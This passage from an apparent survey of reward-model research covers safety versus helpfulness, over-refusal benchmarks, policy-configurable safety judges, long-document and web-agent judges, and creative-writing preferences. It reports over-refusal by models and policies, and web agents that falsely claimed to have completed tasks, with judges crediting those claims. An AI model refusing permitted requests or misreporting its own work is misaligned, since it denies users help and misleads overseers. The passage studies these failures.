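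The researchers then trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other. Models trained on mixtures did well on both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When they multiplied the weight of the harmlessness loss by ten, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

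Razin and colleagues' formula for the linear head shows how accuracy can fall below chance. Suppose the hidden vector has two entries. The first, c, is 1 if the response does what the user asked and 0 if it refuses. The second is h × c, where h is the backbone's estimate of how harmful the request is, from 0 to 1. An entry for h alone would cancel when the two responses are compared, because they share the prompt. A refusal is then (0, 0), an answer to a harmless request is (1, 0) and an answer to a harmful one is (1, 1).

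With ηg = 0.1, each helpfulness pair adds 0.1 to the weight on c, and each harmlessness pair subtracts 0.1 from both weights. Training only on harmlessness pairs therefore lowers the score of every answer, including answers to harmless requests, and training only on helpfulness pairs raises the score of every answer, including harmful ones.

If mixed training ends with weights of 2 and −4, an answer scores 2 − 4h and a refusal scores 0, so the model prefers a refusal whenever h is above 0.5. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a program. If the word "kill" raises h to 0.6, the answer scores −0.4 and the model prefers a refusal. If an unfamiliar kind of harm gives an h of only 0.3, the harmful answer scores 0.8 and the model prefers it to a refusal. How well such a model generalizes depends on whether h measures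 harm itself or features that usually accompany it.

Bai and colleagues also found that some of their early policies pursued harmlessness too far, giving the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They attribute this to their data collection. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful response and steered the conversation towards harm, so the pairs showed what to avoid but not how to reply well. A flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a high score. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

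Later that year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgments, while still using human labels for helpfulness.

### Two errors and RewardBench's refusal pairs

A reward model can make two opposite errors on harmlessness. It can prefer a harmful answer to a refusal, or a refusal to a harmless answer. A model that always prefers refusals, or always prefers answers, avoids one of these errors completely.

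| Request | Better response | Error | Accuracy if the model always prefers refusal | Accuracy if it always prefers compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal or safe answer | Preferring compliance | 100% | 0% |
| Only looks harmful | Helpful answer | Preferring refusal (over-refusal) | 0% | 100% |

If a test has equal numbers of requests that should be refused and requests that should be answered, a reward model that always prefers refusal averages 50%, the same as guessing, and so does one that always prefers answering. In the Safety section of the original RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues included 490 pairs in which the refusal is better and only 250 in which the answer is better. If every pair counts equally, a model that always prefers refusal scores 66% on that section.

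The 250 pairs come from XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words and harmful questions with similar words. Another 154 pairs use its harmful questions. The remaining pairs cover dangerous requests, offensive requests and questions from the Do-Not-Answer dataset. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | Dangerous | Offensive | Do-Not-Answer | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer |
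|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Starling 34B | 84.0 | 97.0 | 61.8 | 97.4 | 93.6 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 93.0 | 95.0 | 78.7 | 91.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 90.4 | 80.5 | 41.6 |
| UltraRM 13B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 37.5 | 66.2 | 94.8 |
| Zephyr Gemma 7B | 25.0 | 61.0 | 25.7 | 51.3 | 92.4 |

ArmoRM and Starling do well on both kinds of request. StableLM and Qwen lean towards refusal, while UltraRM and Zephyr lean towards compliance. Lambert and colleagues attribute UltraRM's tendency to training focused on helpfulness. Data filtering alone can have a large effect, as two versions of Zephyr 7B that differed only in how their preference data was filtered scored 74.3% and 61.0% on Safety.

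The two XSTest columns also help separate a model's overall tendency to prefer refusals from its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that reacted only to alarming words would treat both sets of requests alike, so its two accuracies would add up to about 100. For example, if it preferred refusal on 80% of each set, it would score 80% on the harmful requests and 20% on the harmless ones. Qwen's accuracies add up to 122, UltraRM's to 161 and ArmoRM's to 187. UltraRM therefore seems to distinguish the two kinds of request better than Qwen does, even though it prefers most of the dangerous answers. The comparison is rough because the quality of the written responses also affects the scores.

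Language models prompted to act as judges leaned the same way as UltraRM, but less strongly. *CARMO* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B each ranked at least 95% of the should-answer pairs correctly, but only 74% to 81% of the pairs about dangerous requests.

### Harder borderline requests

XSTest has since become easy for language models. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), current assistants refuse 0.4% to 2.8% of its prompts but 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests designed to look harmful. These rates are for finished assistants, not reward models, but they suggest that a good result on XSTest pairs no longer rules out over-refusal.

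In the safety domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues compare one refusal with three compliant answers, so a model that always preferred refusals would score 100%. Many leading models score above 90% there, which shows that they usually prefer a refusal when it is warranted, but not whether they also prefer refusals when a request is harmless.

A response's style can also distort these judgments. In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues varied the style of safety responses. On one set of safety pairs, InternLM2 7B ranked 95% correctly when the better response had the more elaborate style and 49% when the worse one did. A Skywork model fell only from 96% to 90%, so reward models don't have to be this sensitive to style. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on altered versions of the safety pairs in RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 and found nearly all the models fragile.

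### Partial answers and graded scores

Many good replies to borderline requests fall between a refusal and a full answer. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared five kinds of response: a direct refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offers a safer topic, a partial answer with general information but no actionable detail, and full compliance. They gave these responses to five reward models and to GPT-4o as a judge. Each request came with no stated motive, a harmless one or a malicious one. For example, a request for classic jokes came either from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted to use them offensively.

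On requests that look harmless, most of the models switched from preferring full or partial answers to preferring refusals when the prompt included a malicious motive. Their preferences therefore depended on more than the wording of the request, although the added motives often stated the harm openly. On 440 requests that look harmful, the models disagreed, and two of them, a Tulu model and one built on Gemma, ranked full compliance first whatever the motive.

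The models often scored partial answers lowest among the four alternatives to full compliance. In a separate study by Zheng and colleagues, 480 people in the United States rated responses while role-playing a user with a given motive. They liked partial answers best of these four alternatives, and partial answers had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial answers. But users' reactions are a poor standard for harmlessness, since participants liked full compliance best even when their assigned motive was malicious. The partial answers were also deliberately vague, without disclosing that anything was left out. A reward model could reasonably score them below an open refusal that offers a useful alternative.

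Graded scoring rules can repeat the problem that Bai and colleagues found in their data. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a five-point scale for how far a response fulfils a harmful request. A bare refusal, a warning and a helpful safe alternative all get the best grade, so the scale alone does not reward a policy for writing anything better than a refusal. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains generative reward models with safety criteria that count refusing a harmless request as a failure and allow a limited, helpful answer to rank above a bare refusal.

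OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores safety from 0 to 1 and helpfulness from 1 to 4. In controlled experiments, training with these scores matched or beat refusal training on safety in all four harm categories, and it made the safe responses more helpful.

Other developers use separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scored responses to harmful prompts with a moderation tool and responses to harmless or ambiguous ones with a general reward model. This balanced safety and refusal better than using the general model for every prompt. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averaged a Skywork model's score with GPT-5 mini's verdict on whether the response was a refusal. Training on a safety score alone is riskier. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), a small policy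 trained only on a safety classifier's verdicts came to refuse almost everything, though larger policies did not.

### Kinds of harm absent from training

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that removes a whole category of harm from a reward model's training data and then tests the model on that category. The closest experiments use language models that write responses rather than reward models. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples about harassment and tested them on chemical and biological harms, or fine-tuned them on examples about illegal activities and tested them on misinformation. It sampled five responses to each of 240 test requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

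They left out HarmBench's copyright requests because even models with full safety training did badly on them. They suspect the training data contained few good examples about copyright. This informal evidence suggests that a model trained to refuse many other harms won't necessarily refuse one that involves no violence, hatred or dangerous knowledge.

New prompts are a weaker test of generalization than new categories of harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) trained policies with a reward model and a separate model that scored harm, neither of which was trained on HarmBench. GPT-4o mini rated the trained policies' responses to HarmBench prompts as much less harmful than those of the policy they started from. But the training data may well have covered the same kinds of harm with different wording.

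Bai and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests without learning what harm looks like. They recorded a model's internal activations on helpfulness prompts and measured how far a new prompt's activation vector x lies from them:

distance = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ D⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation vector, Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together, and D keeps only the variance of each entry. The subtraction leaves the part of the distance that comes from unusual combinations of entries. If two entries have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, a prompt at (1, 1) follows the usual pattern and scores 1.1 − 2 = −0.9. A prompt at (1, −1) has equally ordinary entries in an unusual combination and scores 10 − 2 = 8.

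With no harmful examples, a random harmful prompt was farther away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. Ten harmful examples raised this to 94%. With those ten examples, a model with only 13 million parameters reached 86%, slightly more than the much larger model reached without any.

The method could in principle flag a harm that nobody anticipated, but it would also flag unusual harmless requests, and it could miss a new harm phrased like an everyday question. The test compared deliberate attempts to provoke the model with requests for help, which probably differ in tone as well as harm. It didn't include borderline requests as a separate group.

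### Reward models that read a written policy

A reward model can take the rules it should apply as input instead of relying on a fixed idea of harm. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, built such a model, CSRM, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It is given a policy, a conversation and a response, and computes its score from the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe".

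To prevent CSRM from memorizing one policy, the researchers had a language model invent two new rules for each training conversation, one that the response breaks and one that it doesn't. They added and removed rules at random and changed the label to match. They also wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule so that CSRM could learn degrees of severity.

The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right and R is the share of unsafe responses that the model flags. CSRM was trained on BeaverTails conversations but not on the policies in CoSApien or DynaBench.

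| Model | BeaverTails | CoSApien | DynaBench | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on fixed categories | 83.9 | 84.0 | 13.1 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, trained on fixed categories | 80.3 | 86.9 | 38.2 | 83.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, prompted | 76.2 | 81.4 | 73.4 | 90.5 | 63.0 |
| OSS-Safeguard 20B, reasons about the policy | 87.3 | 85.9 | 66.4 | 91.8 | 46.9 |
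| CSRM without the invented rules | 91.0 | 81.5 | 69.2 | – | – |
| CSRM | 91.1 | 94.6 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 83.1 |

The invented rules made almost no difference on BeaverTails but added 13 points on CoSApien. Without them, CSRM was no better on CoSApien's policies than the Llama model it started from. Training on many labelled examples of harm therefore didn't by itself teach the model to apply a new policy.

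Llama Guard's score of 13.1 on DynaBench is weak evidence of how well it judges harm, because many DynaBench policies resemble ordinary instructions more than rules about harm. The prompted Llama model scored 73.4 there, so CSRM's advantage on these policies is small. For XSTest and OR-Bench, another set of borderline requests, Jiang and colleagues used the request itself, preceded by "Sure", as the response. Scores on these two benchmarks therefore measure how well a model classifies requests, not how well it ranks a real answer against a refusal.

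None of the models in the comparison is an ordinary scalar reward model trained on chat preferences. Jiang and colleagues did test how well models rank pairs of responses from Safe-RLHF, where people had marked the safer response. CSRM ranked 76% of the pairs correctly and Llama Guard 59%, but CSRM had been trained on Safe-RLHF data.

Written policies matter most where the right answer differs between places. Insulting the monarch is a crime in Thailand and legal in the United States, and a reward model with a single built-in standard can't be right for both. Developers also differ on what a model should refuse. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) lists 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse and counts refusal as correct in only three.

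Evidence about actual countries or legal settings is scarce. Two of CoSApien's policies come close, one for an Arab publisher and one for a public prosecutor. Jiang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model under each policy. The reward was a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. The table shows the results of reinforcement learning, where higher is better on both measures.

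| Source of the safety score | Arab publisher: safety / helpfulness | Public prosecutor: safety / helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.62 / 4.46 | 0.84 / 4.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, prompted | 0.92 / 3.80 | 0.94 / 4.12 |
| CSRM | 0.77 / 4.75 | 0.85 / 4.89 |

CSRM did best on a measure that combines the safety and helpfulness scores, and Jiang and colleagues call the prompted Llama model overly conservative. A publisher that could be prosecuted for a violation might still prefer the safer policy. How much helpfulness to give up for safety is part of the local standard, and a list of forbidden topics doesn't specify it.

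### A general notion of harm or a set of cues

One view is that reward models learn a general notion of harm, which would let them recognize new kinds. A test of CSRM supports this in part. Given the full policy, CSRM judged 84% of responses that broke exactly one rule unsafe. When the researchers deleted that rule, the rate fell only to 72%, although the model had been trained to accept whatever the policy didn't forbid. When they replaced the rule with explicit permission, the rate fell to 14%. The model evidently applied a learned idea of harm unless the policy explicitly permitted the response. However, the test used kinds of harm that were in the training data, so this idea could be a memorized list rather than a general notion.

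In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers chose which parts of a language model to remove using examples from one category of harm, excluding any that also belonged to a second category. They then tested the model on the second category and concluded that different harms share one mechanism. If so, the language model underlying a reward model may supply a general signal of harm that reward training could use. But the study concerns how models write harmful text, and the same mechanism may not help a reward model judge it.

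The opposing view is that reward models rely on cues such as alarming words and standard refusal phrases. Alarming words can't explain ArmoRM's results on XSTest, where harmful and harmless questions use similar words, but they may explain much of Qwen's results.

Refusal phrases are a more plausible shortcut. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, and two Llama models also used stock phrases. A reward model trained on such refusals could learn to reward the stock phrase on alarming requests, whatever else the response contains. Newer language models vary their refusals and give reasons, so a reward model that learned the stock phrase might not recognize their refusals. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models also had to memorize preferred refusals, which suggests that reward models learn refusal as a special case from examples.

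Reward models probably learn a notion of harm that is broader than a list of words but centred on the harms common in their training data. This would explain why the better models can tell XSTest's safe questions from their unsafe counterparts, while safety-trained language models still mishandle copyright. A stricter test would leave a category of harm out of the training data and also rewrite the refusals in unfamiliar words, so that the model could not rely on recognising the topic or the phrasing.

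## Long conversations, long documents and agent runs

In most preference pairs, each response is short and contains everything the reward model has to judge. But when the model judges a whole conversation, a response to a long document or an agent's trajectory, the evidence is spread over many pages or steps, and most of the text is irrelevant to the verdict. An early mistake, such as opening the wrong customer's account, can spoil every later action even if each one looks sensible. An agent's success also depends on what it changes in its environment, such as a website or a database, and its own description of the run may be wrong.

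### Conversations with several turns

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that most examples in common preference datasets are either single exchanges or two copies of a conversation that differ only in the last reply. Such pairs can still teach a reward model to check the last reply against earlier turns. For example, if a user mentions a nut allergy in the first message and asks for a snack in the fourth, the better reply avoids almonds. But these pairs can't teach the model to judge the earlier replies, because those are identical in both copies. Any part of the score that depends only on them cancels out when the copies are compared, as it does for a shared prompt.

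To create pairs that differ throughout, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro play both user and assistant and continue existing conversations for up to five turns. In one branch, the assistant answered normally. In the other, a hidden change to each user message led it to write a worse reply, for example one that was inconsistent with earlier turns. They added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model built from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on the combined set. They trained a baseline model on the ordinary pairs alone.

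Each reward model then guided three-turn conversations by choosing among two, four or eight candidate replies at every turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now acting as judge, preferred the conversations guided by the new model, and the margin generally grew with the number of candidates. The new model scored no worse on the original RewardBench. However, Gemini both wrote the extra training pairs and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's preferences. The conversations were also limited to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), which is short for a test of consistency.

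Other tests differ in how much of the conversation they cover. *MUSIC* compares whole conversations, while *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares two final replies, with instructions to penalize contradictions and lost context. A reward model could choose well between final replies but be unable to rate a whole conversation. *InterMT* (2025) therefore compares judges with human labels at both levels, in dialogues that mix text and images. For language models that write replies, *TurnWise* (2026) similarly concluded that skill in conversation is distinct from skill in single exchanges, after comparing each model's replies in conversations with its own replies to equivalent single prompts.

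### Long documents

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, a set of 1,900 test items with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The tasks include answering questions about a document, summarizing it and citing it correctly. Automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference answer, determine which response is better. The researchers often produced the worse responses by removing relevant passages from the input, or adding irrelevant ones, before a language model answered.

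In a first test on questions about a single document, a 70-billion-parameter generative reward model was almost always right when the document had fewer than 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four models tested fell below 50% accuracy. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent on the full range of tasks, with results on the original RewardBench for comparison.

| Model | 4K tokens | 8K | 32K | 128K | RewardBench |
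|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9 | 59.7 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.4 | 57.1 | 64.2 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Con-J 7B | 65.4 | 55.0 | 16.8 | 0.8 | 84.4 |
| Con-J 7B, long-context training | 65.4 | 55.4 | 48.2 | 73.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.9 | 48.2 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, long-context training | 60.3 | 51.8 | 53.3 | 87.0 | 78.1 |

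An accuracy of 0% means that the model gave no usable verdict, since guessing would get half the pairs right. Gemma 2 can read only about 8,000 tokens and Con-J about 32,000, which explains why their accuracy collapsed at greater lengths. Models that could fit the long inputs also failed. They often ignored the required output format or wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict.

Qwen2.5 72B did better at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000, so length alone doesn't make the task impossible. Part of that rise comes from the mix of tasks. Nearly half of the longest items are questions about a single document, while 60% of the shortest are summaries or safety items, so scores at different lengths aren't strictly comparable.

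Tang and colleagues argue that reward models fail here mainly because they learn to judge qualities of the response, such as helpfulness, and neglect whether the document supports it. Their measurements showed that the models gave too little attention to the most important passages and too much to irrelevant text. Extending Con-J's context length without training it to use the document helped somewhat on long inputs but lowered its accuracy on short ones.

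Their own training method has two stages. In the first, they pick out the passages needed to judge a response and have a strong language model write a verdict from those passages alone. They then put the irrelevant text back and train the reward model to give the same verdict on the full document. In the second, several models score each response separately and vote, and the reward model learns to prefer explanations that agree with the majority.

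This training improved Con-J on very long inputs with almost no loss on short ones, but Qwen3 8B lost 3.4 points on RewardBench, mainly on reasoning and the harder chat pairs. Both models still performed close to chance at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The training apparently helped them return a verdict more than it helped them reach the correct one.

Scalar reward models can't fail in the same way, because they always return a number. Skywork-V2 Llama 8B averaged about 73% over the seven pairwise tasks before any of this training and 72% after it. A generative Skywork model with the same Llama backbone averaged 56%. This is a counterexample to the view that generative models cope better with unfamiliar inputs, although the two models also had different training data. The scalar model may not have needed the document to reach 73%, because a response written from a damaged document may look vague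 or incomplete by itself. Scoring the same pairs with the document removed would show how much that helps.

A developer can also split the judgment into smaller ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on long responses about a document, in which a judge checks whether the document supports each claim. Each check covers only one claim, but the judge still has to find the relevant passage.

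### Expert verdicts on web agents

With agents, the text to be judged includes actions and their results. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models. The agents attempted tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and using office software. Six experts labelled whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck in a loop. When two experts labelled the same trajectory, they agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded.

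The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of twelve judges, all prompted language models, and with those of the rules that the original benchmarks use to detect success. Precision is the share of trajectories marked successful that were actually successful, and recall is the share of successful trajectories that the judge marked successful.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
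| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, given the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, given the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, given summaries of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No language model judge reached 70% precision. If a developer used one to collect successful runs for training, more than three in ten of the collected runs would be failures.

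Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. If half of 100 runs succeed, it accepts 40 successes and 10 failures, so its precision is 80%. On harder tasks where only 20 of 100 runs succeed, it accepts 16 successes and 16 failures, and its precision falls to 50% even though its error rates haven't changed.

The rules err in the other direction, by undercounting successes. One task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the rule accepts only the name. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common kinds of website, experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded 42.3% of the time and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. The rules put these rates at 25.6% and 29.5%, and GPT-4o as a judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%.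 Both automatic methods ranked the two agents in the wrong order.

### A plausible report of a failed task

In one of these trajectories, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the right cereal, put it in the cart and reported that the cheapest one was a 10.4-ounce box of Cocoa Puffs. The message was true, but the agent never placed the order. The GPT-4o judge still wrote that the agent had bought the cereal. In another run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the run successful.

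A reward model that reads only the final message can't detect either failure. A check of the shop's records could, because they would contain no order. According to *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the customer-service benchmark τ-bench uses this kind of check, comparing the database at the end of a run with the correct final database. This avoids trusting the agent's account, but someone has to specify the correct final state for every task.

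Seeing the final page helped a judge built on GPT-4o mini only slightly. Its precision was 64.5% with a screenshot and 60.7% without the screenshot or the page's text, so it based its verdicts mostly on the agent's own actions and reasoning. Reward models for mathematics similarly kept most of their value when Xu and colleagues removed the question. Relying on the agent's own account is a greater risk in reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to describe its work more favorably without doing it better.

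Desktop tasks raise the same problems. *CUARewardBench* (2025) contains 272 trajectories from seven agents using ten categories of software, plus labels for 346 important steps. People judged every run again, although scripts for checking success already existed. They marked a run as a failure if the final state didn't match the instruction or if the agent caused harm that someone would have to undo. General vision-language models judged these runs better than models specialized in computer use. Most of the specialized models couldn't follow the instructions for judging, which *CUARewardBench* attributes to forgetting during their training.

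Counting a verdict only when several differently prompted judges agreed raised precision to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the runs marked as failures had actually failed. Some runs presumably get no verdict under this rule. Newer benchmarks cover more applications and agents. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) describes CUAStepBench, which labels every step in runs covering 177 applications. *OSReward* (2026) collects runs from many agents because agents differ in how they act, how much they write and how they fail, so a judge tested on one agent might only have learned that agent's habits.

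### Agents and benchmarks absent from training

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tested directly whether a model that predicts success carries over to new agents. Their model, Precog-RM, doesn't read the whole trajectory as text. A fixed text encoder turns each action and each response from the environment into a vector, and a small trained network combines these into one vector for the run. For every new task, the researchers supply four successful and four failed runs and average each group. If a new run lies at distance d₊ from the average success and d₋ from the average failure, then

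P(success) = e^(−d₊) / (e^(−d₊) + e^(−d₋)).

With distances of 1.2 and 2.2, the predicted probability of success is 73%. Precog-RM needs labelled examples of a new task before it can score that task.

The researchers measured its performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As in the test of the energy score, this is the chance that a random successful run scores higher than a random failed one, and guessing would give 0.5. Suppose two successful runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three failed ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The successful run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Unlike precision, AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff or on how many runs succeed.

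The runs came from three agents, built on DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini, that attempted tasks from τ²-Bench (customer service), BFCLv3 (calling software functions) and AgentClinic (diagnosing simulated patients). All the test tasks were new to Precog-RM. When it was trained on runs from one agent and tested on runs from another, its average AUROC was 0.795. Training on two agents and testing on the third raised the average to 0.835, with an improvement for each of the three agents. When the training data included the tested agent, the average was about 0.86.

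The results across benchmarks were much worse. The table shows AUROC for training on runs from all three agents.

| Trained on | τ²-Bench | BFCLv3 | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 0.923 | 0.745 | 0.619 |
| BFCLv3 | 0.763 | 0.879 | 0.617 |
| AgentClinic | 0.796 | 0.777 | 0.793 |
| The two other benchmarks | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
| All three benchmarks | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

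On a benchmark it had not been trained on, Precog-RM always did worse than the same network with random weights. The untrained network does well because the text encoder already places similar events close together, and the eight labelled runs show which events go with success. Training emphasizes the differences that matter in the training domain at the expense of others, including some that matter in another domain.

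This may explain why a variety of agents helped. Two agents that handle the same refund request may use different words and take different routes, but the same events decide whether they succeed. Training on both makes the network less likely to rely on one agent's habits. Different events decide success in medical diagnosis than in refunds, so a second irrelevant benchmark adds little.

Gill and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to the variety of agents, since all agents attempted the same tasks. That is probably too strong, because a second agent also adds more runs and could add tasks that the first one lacked. The researchers kept only tasks on which an agent had at least eight successes and eight failures, which in BFCLv3 left 36 training tasks for GPT-5-mini and 93 for DeepSeek. The negative result on benchmarks is also limited, because training on two unrelated domains is weak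 evidence about training on thirty. When the mixed training set included the target domain, performance barely dropped, as the row for all three benchmarks shows.

Some outcomes can't be fully predicted from the trajectory. One test in AgentClinic removed the final diagnosis and had the same agent write it again ten times from the same interview. Across the three agents, the ten diagnoses were all correct or all incorrect in only 40% to 61% of interviews. Even the best possible prediction from the interview would therefore have an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95.

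The transfer between agents was good enough to be useful in reinforcement learning. While training Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks, the researchers stopped each run as soon as Precog-RM was confident in its prediction, which they used as the reward. The initial labelled examples came from Qwen3-Next-80B. One confidence threshold saved 47% of the computation, and the trained policy solved 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training and 20.8% before training. The difference from ordinary training is within the variation between repeated runs. A lower threshold saved 63%, but the policy solved only 28.3% of the tasks.

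### Choosing actions on new websites

Predicting the outcome of a run doesn't reveal which action to take next. Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026), in *Best-of-Q*, trained a small network to score individual actions. At each step, a web agent proposes three actions and carries out the one with the highest score. The score estimates Q(s, a), the expected future reward after action a in situation s, where the only reward is 1 for completing the task. Training moves the score towards

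r + 0.99 × V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation. An action that leads to success ten steps later is worth about 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, while one that leads to a dead end is worth about 0. This passes credit back from the outcome to early actions without anyone labelling individual steps.

A scorer trained on other travel sites still helped an agent on Google Flights. The agent, built on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, completed 26.2% of tasks without a scorer, 48.3% with one trained on Google Flights, and 42.7% with one trained on two other flight sites and a cruise site. The scorer trained on other sites therefore gave about three quarters of the gain that the Google Flights scorer did. But each result has a margin of about six points, so the difference between the two scorers is uncertain. The scorer trained on other sites also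 needed more training runs, partly because fewer runs on those sites succeeded.

Transfer between agents was weaker. The table shows success rates across all 15 websites in the benchmark.

| Source of the scorer's training runs | Qwen 7B agent | Qwen 72B agent |
|---|---|---|
| No scorer | 38.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4.1 agent | 43.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 72B agent | 45.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 7B agent | 55.7% | 71.3% |

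This seems to reverse the finding of *Divergent Paths*, where scores carried over between agents but not between benchmarks, but the two papers ran different tests. The new domains in *Best-of-Q* were much closer to the training domains, since booking a flight takes similar steps on any travel site. *Divergent Paths* tested transfer between tasks with little in common, such as customer service and medical diagnosis. Changing the agent also matters more when scoring single actions, as in *Best-of-Q*, because an action's value depends on which agent has to finish the task. GPT-4.1 may recover from a wrong click that leaves a smaller model stuck. Precog-RM scored completed runs in its main tests, and it had eight labelled runs from the new agent to show what success looked like.

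A good scorer is also limited by the actions the agent proposes. Biré and colleagues examined a flight search that the smaller Qwen agent consistently failed, using a successful GPT-4.1 run as the standard. In about half of the steps, none of the agent's proposals matched GPT-4.1's action. When one did, the scorer chose it only about 27% of the time, no better than picking one of three at random. The 27% may understate the scorer's accuracy, because other actions could also have led to the right flights.

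## Creative writing and other matters of taste

Experts usually agree on whether an agent completed a task such as ordering cereal, but two careful readers can prefer different stories from the same pair without either being mistaken. A reward model for creative writing therefore has to match readers' preferences rather than a set of correct answers, and disagreement among readers limits how accurate it can be.

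### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose 70% of readers prefer story A to story B, and a test uses one random reader's choice as the label. A reward model that scores A higher is right 70% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing something about the reader. Two random readers agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A good reward model's accuracy can therefore exceed the rate at which two annotators agree.

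The ceiling also depends on how many readers label each pair. If 70% of readers prefer A and the label is the majority choice of three readers, the label is A with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%. With eleven readers, the probability is 92%. Researchers can also raise the ceiling by discarding pairs on which readers are closely divided. An accuracy near the ceiling on one writing benchmark can therefore be well below it on another.

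Language models used as judges also match human ratings less closely when people disagree with each other. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's ratings was 0.43 on all responses but 0.28 on those that people disagreed about most.

### Pairs without obvious errors

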